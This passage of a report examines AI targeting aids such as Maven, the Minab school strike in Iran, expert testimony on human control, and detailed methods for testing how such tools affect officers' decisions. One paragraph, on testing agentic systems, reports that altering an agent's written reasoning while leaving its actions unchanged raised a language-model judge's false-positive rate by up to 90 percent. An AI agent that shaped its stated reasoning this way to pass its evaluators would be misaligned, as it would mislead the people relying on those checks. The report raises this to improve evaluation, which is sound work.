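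The Pentagon has not confirmed any of this. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that an investigation began in March and that investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. In July, lawmakers pressed the Pentagon to publish the results (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Common Dreams reported that the Pentagon planned to withhold them until after the November midterm elections (*Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*, 2026). As of October 23, the Pentagon had not announced a release date.

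### Would the strike have happened without Maven?

Maven's role in the Minab strike is reported but not officially established. Even if Bloomberg's sources are right, it isn't clear how much difference the software made, because an outdated record can also mislead an officer reading a printed list.

Maven could have made the error more likely in two ways. It may have replaced a slower step in which an analyst would have checked a recent photograph and noticed a playground. An officer may also have taken its recommendation as independent confirmation of the old record, when the recommendation was based on that record.

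The officers might have accepted the old label anyway. To find out, investigators would need to know when someone last updated the record, which images were available on February 28, and what each reviewer opened before approving the site.

The strike also may not have been urgent. Unlike a building, a missile launcher can be driven away within minutes. There may have been good military reasons to attack Revolutionary Guard buildings on the first day, before the people in them could leave. But for a site whose record was years old, a short delay would have done much less harm than a mistake. A list that shows launchers and buildings in the same format, all due to be struck on the same day, can hide this difference in urgency.

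*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the Minab strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The comparison is imperfect because a semi-autonomous weapon carries out part of an attack by itself, whereas in Bloomberg's account Maven made a recommendation and people did the rest.

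### The September 2026 hearing

*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) describes testimony on military AI given to the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the US House of Representatives on September 16, 2026.

Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, argued that a person's approval doesn't prove that the person was in control. Mysyshyn said the person often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the recommendation. Someone who supervises several AI systems at once might not notice that one is wrong in time to stop it. Mysyshyn cited Ukraine as an example of AI shortening decisions from hours to minutes.

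Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA argued that when AI compresses the steps before a strike, it becomes difficult to establish afterward whether anyone exercised real judgment. For example, a record that an officer clicked "approve" at 10:04 does not show whether the officer spent an hour on the case or two seconds.

The problem is partly staffing. If software proposes 60 sites an hour and a proper check takes 15 minutes, a headquarters needs 15 people checking all the time. With five people, it can check 20 sites an hour and leave 40 unchecked, or spend only five minutes on each of the 60. Buying faster software without hiring more reviewers makes the shortage worse, unless the headquarters also limits how many sites move forward.

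Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, urged lawmakers to look beyond how autonomous a system is and ask whether it relies on statistical inference, what happens when it fails in a particular environment, and whether anyone can audit its decisions later. A small change in a statistical model's input can produce a very different output. Investigators may also be unable to work out why a complex system made a recommendation. Investigators at Minab might face this difficulty, although an outdated label in a database should be easier to trace than a neural network's judgment.

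The testimony gave lawmakers expert opinion without measurements of how well reviewers perform, but it did identify a gap in the rules. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow people to exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force, but software that only proposes targets isn't a weapon of either kind. The autonomous weapons treaty that countries were discussing at the United Nations in November 2026 would have a similar limit. The UN definition covers systems that both select and strike targets, so it would leave out Maven, according to Bot Mutiny, citing The Intercept.

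### Precision and legal review

Supporters of AI targeting argue that it makes attacks more precise. The Pentagon's 2023 strategy for adopting AI set a goal of "fast, precise and resilient kill chains", and Palantir presents Maven as a way to protect civilians.

A precise weapon lands where its user aims it, even if the user has misidentified the target. By the UN mission's account, the missiles at Minab were precise in this sense, which made the mistaken identification more deadly because the missiles hit the school itself.

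AI could improve target identification by comparing every proposed site with school registers, hospital lists and recent satellite images, and flagging any conflict. People could do this for ten sites in a day, but not for a thousand. This is a good argument for such tools, but no public comparison shows that a fielded system reduced civilian harm in this way. The counts of civilian harm in Somalia rose, for reasons that may have had little to do with Maven.

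Defenders also point to legal review, which can catch a strike that is unlawful on the stated facts but can miss one whose facts are wrong unless someone checks them separately. Israel says that its analysts check each target against international law, and US staffs include military lawyers. But if the file lists a primary school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, a lawyer who would have stopped an attack on a school may apply the law correctly and still conclude that the building is a lawful target.

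Kahn and colleagues argue that critics often blame a tool for human error, except where official procedures tell operators to follow its recommendations without thinking. They are right about responsibility, since officers remain answerable for what they approve, but their argument is less helpful for preventing errors. On the Vincennes, people made the altitude error, but a large screen that showed altitude would have made it easier to catch.

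### When the list becomes the default

A long list of ready targets may make striking the default. For example, a commander might start the day with 40 sites on a screen, each with coordinates, a matched weapon and a button to approve the strike. If the software and staff have prepared only these strikes, someone would have to plan any alternative from scratch, such as watching a site for another day, blocking a road or having diplomats deliver a warning.

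The list also changes what commanders have to justify. They can approve a site with one click, but may have to explain removing it to whoever added it. A superior might also ask why the force struck only 25 of its 40 targets, which nobody would have asked if the software had never found the other 15. By the afternoon, commanders may have moved from discussing whether striking serves the purpose of the operation to discussing which site to strike first.

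The earlier experiments on default options and on the Navy's response lists make this plausible, but neither used a list of targets. The Navy's shorter list made officers' orders milder, so a list can restrain a commander as well as lead one to use force, depending on what is on it.

A rise in the number of strikes does not by itself show that commanders have become readier to approve them. For example, a commander who sees 2 sites a day and approves half of them orders one strike a day. If software raises the number of sites to 40 and the commander approves only a fifth, there are 8 strikes a day, even though the commander has become more selective. More than twice as many strikes in Somalia, or thousands of targets in Iran, could therefore result from longer lists without any change in how readily commanders approve each site, though the danger to people living nearby increases either way.

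Other evidence counts against a strong default effect. West Point cadets rarely changed their answers on an AI's advice, and Israeli personnel hesitated more over AI recommendations than over human ones. In Afghanistan, civilian casualties from air attacks fell after new guidance in 2009, which suggests that orders from senior commanders can restrain strikes even when aircraft and video are readily available. Political leaders also often decide to use force before anyone consults the target list. In Iran, the list helped determine what US forces hit on the first day, but there is no public evidence that it led the government to start the war.

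A longer target list can give a commander more options. A commander trying to shut down an air-defense network, for example, can use a list of 40 sites to choose a radar in the desert over one beside an apartment block. If the list has only two sites, both might be in the city.

Designers could show commanders that waiting is an option by adding to each target's entry when someone last looked at the site and what the force would lose by leaving it for a day. The force might lose its whole opportunity to strike a launcher that is about to move, but it would often lose little by taking time to get a new photograph of a building that was labeled years ago.

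## How can these effects be measured?

An experiment could show whether commanders hold off more often when a target list gives the date of the last photograph of each site. But a count of approved strikes wouldn't explain why. Commanders might approve fewer because the date showed them that a site's label was old, because the strike no longer seemed urgent, or because they thought of another option, such as sending a drone to check the site. Researchers therefore need separate measures of what commanders noticed, how urgent the situation seemed, which options they considered and how good their decisions were.

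Situation awareness and task performance don't always improve together. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between them. In the simulated frigate study by Hodgetts and colleagues, both aids had improved awareness in earlier tests, but neither helped students defend the ship, so an evaluation based only on awareness would have favored them.

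### What people noticed

In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), a researcher freezes a simulation at an unpredictable moment, blanks the screen and asks questions with known answers. The researcher might ask an officer where the nearest enemy unit is, which friendly unit it threatens and where it will be in ten minutes. These questions test noticing, understanding and anticipating, and researchers should score each separately.

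Mica Endsley, who developed SAGAT, found in a 2021 meta-analysis that the technique detected an expected difference between conditions in about 85 percent of 152 studies. The figure for a rival method, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), was 64 percent. SPAM leaves the display on and times people's answers while they keep working, so a slow answer may only mean that the person was busy.

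SAGAT tests what people can recall in front of a blank screen, so an officer who knows where to look up the fuel level but hasn't memorized it gets no credit. Officers can also learn from the questions what to watch for before the next freeze. Asking people to rate their own awareness is easier, but the ratings mostly reflect how confident they feel.

Eye tracking records where officers look without interrupting them. It can show whether an officer looked at a report about a weak bridge, but not whether the officer understood it. Hodgetts and colleagues note that longer fixations (pauses of the gaze) can mean that people are having difficulty extracting information. A long look at a new display is therefore not necessarily a good sign.

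Military testers have no standard method for measuring awareness, according to *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023), so practice varies between programs. If one program finds better awareness using a questionnaire and another finds it using questions asked while the screen is frozen, their results aren't comparable.

### How urgent it seemed

The most direct way to measure perceived urgency is to ask people when they must decide, then compare their answers with the real deadline. Suppose an enemy column will reach a bridge at 14:16, and every action open to the commander takes 4 minutes to carry out. The real deadline is 14:12, so a commander who answers 14:07 has put it 5 minutes too early.

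When researchers ask officers to estimate a deadline, they should report both the average error and the average size of the errors regardless of direction. If one officer's estimate is 5 minutes early and another's is 5 minutes late, the average error is zero, although both were wrong. Asking the question can also change officers' awareness of the deadline, because some will work it out only when asked.

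The temporal demand scale of the NASA-TLX questionnaire measures how rushed people felt. It can supplement the deadline question but not replace it, since people may feel rushed because they had a lot to read rather than because the deadline seemed close. They also fill in the questionnaire after the task, when they may know how it turned out.

Decision time alone is hard to interpret. Suppose two officers both decide after 4 minutes when they had 12. One gives the correct deadline, reports low temporal demand and explains that the enemy's route was obvious. The other thinks the deadline was at 5 minutes and felt very rushed. A log of decision times would record 4 minutes for both, even though the first officer was confident and the second was under pressure.

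### Which options they considered

Researchers can ask officers to list their options before they see a tool's output and again after. Suppose an officer first lists attacking, blocking the road, and waiting for a drone. If the second list contains only two kinds of attack, the tool may have narrowed the options the officer considered. Coders who don't know which list came first can sort the options into types and apply the variety calculation used earlier for the software's plans.

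Writing the first list may protect people from the effect under study, because someone who has just written "wait for a drone" is less likely to forget that option. To address this, researchers could have a randomly chosen half of the officers skip the first list, then compare the final lists of the two halves.

People also forget options they rejected within a second or two, and some add options afterward to look thorough. Recordings can help when a team talks as it works. Hutchins and Kowalski used transcripts of Navy crews, who are trained to report their actions aloud, and found that captains and their tactical officers often talked through their reasoning as well.

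Asking people whether a tool influenced them isn't enough. In the Navy's response-list experiment, the shorter list changed officers' orders but not their threat ratings, so a questionnaire about the threat would have missed the effect. The officers might not have noticed the effect either.

### How good the decision was

Researchers can't judge a decision by a single outcome, because luck also affects how it turns out. They can instead ask experts to score the decision or run it many times in a simulation. The experts should not know whether the officer had the tool. Researchers also need to put every plan in the same format before scoring, because experts may recognize software by its tidy wording.

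Experts may reward plans that follow doctrine and judge an officer careless for doing something unusual, even if it would have worked. Hutchins and Kowalski met a related problem. In one of their scenarios, a crew could turn its ship to see whether an approaching aircraft turned to follow, which would have helped reveal the pilot's intent. Only one team did this. The researchers thought it was a good idea, but they couldn't mark the other teams down for omitting it because it wasn't required.

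Simulations can also mislead by undervaluing caution. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a US Army Cyber Institute prototype that lets small-unit leaders test plans in a simulation. The current version can't represent a squad sending a few soldiers ahead to scout, so a plan would get no credit for scouting before an attack. The scoring used to train its AI rewards killing enemies, penalizes losing friendly soldiers and adds a little for each move toward the enemy. That scoring may be reasonable for teaching software to attack, but it would be a poor way to evaluate an officer who decided to wait.

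Researchers increasingly use language models as judges, mainly to grade AI agents' work. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which altering an agent's written reasoning, while leaving its actions unchanged, raised a judge's false-positive rate by up to 90 percent. Rewording the scoring instructions without changing their meaning also changed verdicts. Written reasons may sway human experts too, so it seems safer to have them score an officer's plan before they read the officer's reasons for it.

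### Where to run the test

| Setting | What it gains | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Survey with short scenarios | Hundreds of people can answer versions that differ in one detail | Little pressure and no consequences |
| Simulated task | Events unfold in real time under the researcher's control | The job is simpler than the real one |
| Staff exercise | Officers work with colleagues and their usual procedures | Few staffs take part, and they differ in many ways |
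| Wargame | An opponent reacts to each decision | Every game takes a different course |
| Operational logs | The decisions and their consequences are real | Nobody assigned the tool at random, and the right answer is often unknown |

Surveys are best for isolating a cause. *The Prompt War* (2025), a study of how language models decide on military interventions, gave models the same text with small changes in seven factors, such as international condemnation, and ran each version 100 times. It argues that people can't play wargames with AI often enough to separate the effects of such factors. A person can't answer the same question 100 times either, but a survey can give different versions to many people, as in the West Point study.

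Staff exercises and wargames can show effects that a survey can't, such as a junior officer deciding not to challenge software that the chief of staff likes. But their samples are smaller than they appear. If 60 officers worked as three staffs of 20, researchers would have only three independent plans to compare, because the officers on each staff influence one another.

Operational logs record what people do when lives depend on their decisions, but approval rates alone are hard to interpret. Richard and colleagues point out that these rates rise both when a system becomes more reliable and when approval becomes routine. They recommend recording each rejection and the reason for it. It would also help to log which evidence the officer opened and for how long, and to check a random sample of approvals and rejections later against better information.

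A sensible research program would look for an effect in a survey, test it in a simulated task and then check whether it also appears in a few staff exercises. An effect found in all three would be much more convincing than one found in a single large survey.

### Making the comparison fair

In random assignment, chance decides who gets the tool. If officers decide for themselves, those who choose the tool may also be better planners, and researchers would then mistake their skill for an effect of the tool. Random assignment can still produce uneven groups, especially when the groups are small, but it doesn't systematically favor either one.

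When the same people work with and without the tool, researchers need to vary the order so that practice doesn't favor one condition, as it may have in the first DASH trial. Each scenario should also appear equally often with and without the tool, in case some scenarios are easier than others.

Researchers can test whether people catch a tool's mistakes by planting errors in its suggestions. A careful officer must be able to detect each error from the material provided. For example, a plan might send tanks over a bridge that one of the reports describes as too weak. If nothing in the file mentioned the bridge, accepting the plan wouldn't be evidence of overreliance. Some suggestions also have to be right, or an officer who rejects everything will get a perfect score.

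The number of planted errors also matters. If half of a tool's suggestions are wrong, officers will soon become suspicious. An error rate of one in 50 may be closer to a real tool's, but it gives researchers very little data from each person.

The comparison group needs the same resources as the group with the tool. If engineers spent two weeks preparing the software's data, the staff working without it should have equally well-organized data and time to study them. If the tool's users had an hour of training, the other group should have an hour of practice with its own equipment. Otherwise, the comparison would show only that better-prepared teams perform better.

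Other members of the team can also distort the result. Hutchins and Kowalski found that late or poorly phrased reports from supporting crew members affected even experienced captains. They recommended using trained assistants in those roles who would perform the same way for every captain.

### A worked example

The following study would test whether a countdown and a set of suggested plans change officers' decisions when the facts stay the same.

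Each officer commands a brigade in six short scenarios. In one, an enemy column will reach a bridge 16 minutes after the start, and every action takes 4 minutes, so the officer has 12 minutes to decide. All officers get the same map, list of units and six reports, and every screen has an ordinary clock. In three of the scenarios, the officer also sees a red countdown to the column's arrival. One of these three comes with no suggested plan, one with a single plan and one with three plans, and the three scenarios without the countdown are divided the same way. With training and questions, a session would take about two and a half hours.

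The suggestions are written in advance, so everyone sees the same ones. Each officer gets suggestions in four scenarios, two of which contain a planted error. Half of the officers get a flawed single plan with the countdown and a flawed set of three plans without it. The other half get the flawed single plan without the countdown and the flawed set with it. In the flawed set, the plan with the error is listed first and the other two are workable.

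The conditions rotate through the scenarios in six different orders, and each order has both arrangements of errors, which makes 12 versions of the study. A computer assigns officers to versions at random. The researchers publish three main hypotheses before collecting any data:

| Hypothesis | Measure | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A countdown makes the deadline seem closer | Estimated deadline minus real deadline | Countdown or none |
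| A single suggestion narrows the option set | Types of option the officer lists | One plan or none |
| A countdown leads more officers to adopt a flawed plan | Whether the officer chooses the flawed plan | Flawed suggestions with or without a countdown |

Each scenario pauses once, at a random point in its first four minutes, while the officer answers three questions about the situation and says when a decision is due. After choosing, the officer lists every option considered, including waiting, and rates temporal demand, or how rushed the task felt. The scenarios without suggestions show which options officers think of unaided, so nobody has to write a list of possible options beforehand. Coders also count the options that weren't among the suggestions, because an officer who sees three plans on the screen can list those three without thinking of any others.

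Three experts score the final plans blind. Their scores can reveal a net benefit from the tool, because sound suggestions might raise them by more than flawed ones lower them.

The first hypothesis could be wrong because the countdown shows the time until the column arrives, without subtracting the 4 minutes needed to act. Some officers might therefore place the deadline too late even though they feel more rushed, so the statistical tests should allow for a change in either direction.

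For the estimated deadline and the number of options, the researchers would fit a model of the form

result = baseline + countdown + plans + (countdown × plans) + officer + scenario + error.

The officer term accounts for some officers consistently listing more options than others, and the scenario term accounts for some problems being harder. The term in parentheses tests whether suggestions have a different effect when a countdown is running. Researchers would use a similar model for yes-or-no results to analyze whether officers chose the flawed plan. An officer who catches the first planted error may distrust everything afterward, so the researchers should repeat that analysis using only the first flawed suggestion each officer saw.

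### How many officers?

The number needed depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. Suppose a single suggestion matters if it reduces the list by half a type of option on average. Suppose also that this change varies among officers with a standard deviation of 1.25 types. The standardized effect is then

d = 0.5/1.25 = 0.4.

The number of officers needed is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)²/d².

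The value of z₁ depends on how small a risk of a false positive the researchers will accept. The usual limit is 5 percent, but dividing it among three hypotheses gives about 1.7 percent for each, and z₁ = 2.39. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, z₂ = 0.84. So

n = (2.39 + 0.84)²/0.4² ≈ 66.

If each officer saw only one scenario and results varied by the same amount, this comparison would need about 131 officers with one plan and another 131 with none. Giving each officer several scenarios requires many fewer officers, but one scenario can influence responses to the next.

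The third hypothesis needs more officers because a yes-or-no result carries less information. Suppose 30 percent adopt a flawed plan without a countdown and 50 percent with one, and an officer's two choices are independent. Then 35 percent of officers would adopt only the flawed plan with the countdown, and 15 percent only the one without. The other half make the same choice both times and don't help to show a difference. If D is the share whose choices differ (0.5) and δ is the difference between conditions (0.2),

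n = (z₁√D + z₂√(D − δ²))²/δ² ≈ 128.

Rounding up to 132 puts 11 officers in each of the 12 versions. To allow for one in ten dropping out, the researchers should recruit about 147. All these inputs are guesses that a small pilot study could improve. If the countdown raised adoption of flawed plans only from 30 to 40 percent, the study would need about 480 officers.

### What ten participants can show

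Even at the usual 5 percent significance level, a study with ten participants who each work in both conditions has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is at least about one standard deviation. In the example, a suggestion would have to remove 1.25 types of option from the average list. If it removed half a type, the study would detect the effect only about one time in five.

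Small studies also exaggerate the effects they detect. With ten people and the same variation, an average change has to reach about 0.9 types to be statistically significant, so if the true change were 0.5, a significant result would overstate it by nearly 80 percent or more. In the CAE and Dstl experiment, every significant paired difference that Price and colleagues list was at least 0.8 standard deviations. The study would probably have missed any smaller effects.

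A study with ten participants can show that the instructions are confusing, that nobody can read the display, or that there is a very large problem with the tool. But a nonsignificant result from ten people is poor evidence that the tool is harmless.

### Obstacles to independent tests

Technical testing often comes first. Corbett evaluates whether AGAMOTTO transfers data correctly, learns quickly enough and produces good results in simulation, but leaves measuring the burden on leaders' time and attention to a planned study. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 testing practices and also left assessing human supervision to future research, because it requires experiments with people. This order is understandable, since software has to work before officers can usefully be tested with it. But Singh (2025) reports, in a presentation on human-AI systems, that changing only how the human was involved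 significantly changed results while technical performance stayed the same. The Pentagon guidebook *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) calls for testing human-machine teaming and calibrated trust during development, which would catch such problems while the design is still easy to change.

Classified data make it hard for outsiders to repeat a study. Researchers could publish the method and an unclassified set of scenarios, and have a cleared team run the same study on real data. The team could then release the sample size and overall results without revealing the sensors' capabilities. If the public and classified versions gave very different results, that would be a reason not to rely on the public one.

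Senior officers are few and have little time to take part in studies. Researchers can develop the scenarios with captains and majors, then use the same materials at several staff colleges and combine the results. They could also test a smaller group of senior commanders to see whether they respond very differently. Using only cadets would be easier, but cadets haven't had to defend a decision to a superior or live with its consequences.

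Vendors know their software best, but they have an interest in favorable results. CAE employees nonetheless published unfavorable findings about their own assistant. A vendor can reasonably install the system and train its users, but someone else should choose the scenarios, plant the errors and analyze the data. Agreeing in advance to publish the results would keep a company from releasing only its successful trials.

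The Pentagon's independent testing office has lost much of its capacity to measure these effects. According to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered in May 2025 that the office be cut from 126 civilian positions to 30, and it had 45 by that September. The reorganization also eliminated a directorate whose work included emerging technologies. By February 2026, the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programs on one fast-track route to deployment.

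GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by the US Congress's watchdog, reports that the office's whole oversight list fell from 265 programs to 173 in a year. Some programs left the list because they had finished testing or the Pentagon had canceled them. But GAO also found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. It raised the need for more secure workspace for classified programs and a government-run store of test data. The audit covers weapon programs in general, so it doesn't show how many decision-support tools went untested.

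Software can also change during a trial. If a vendor updates a model halfway through, the first 60 officers and the last 60 will have used different tools. Researchers can freeze one version for the whole study and record its settings, but this may not be enough for AI agents with a lasting memory. Richard and colleagues give the example of an agent that maintains a shared picture of the situation across changes of watch. The agent keeps its own inferences along with the observations, so its behavior can change without an update to prompt a retest. Erasing its memory before each session would make the test repeatable but might remove the ability that made the agent useful.

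A decision-support agent can give two staffs different plans from identical information. A study that shows every officer the same stored plan therefore tests how people respond to that plan, and the agent's next plan may be better or worse. To evaluate the agent itself, researchers could run it 50 times on each scenario and give each officer one of the resulting plans at random. They would need more officers, because differences between the plans would add variation to the officers' responses.

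Richard and colleagues suggest setting conditions for when test evidence expires and naming someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty. A headquarters might repeat a small set of scenarios, including some planted errors, after every software update and every few months between updates. If officers began to miss errors they used to catch, the headquarters could stop relying on the earlier results and investigate whether the software or its users had changed.
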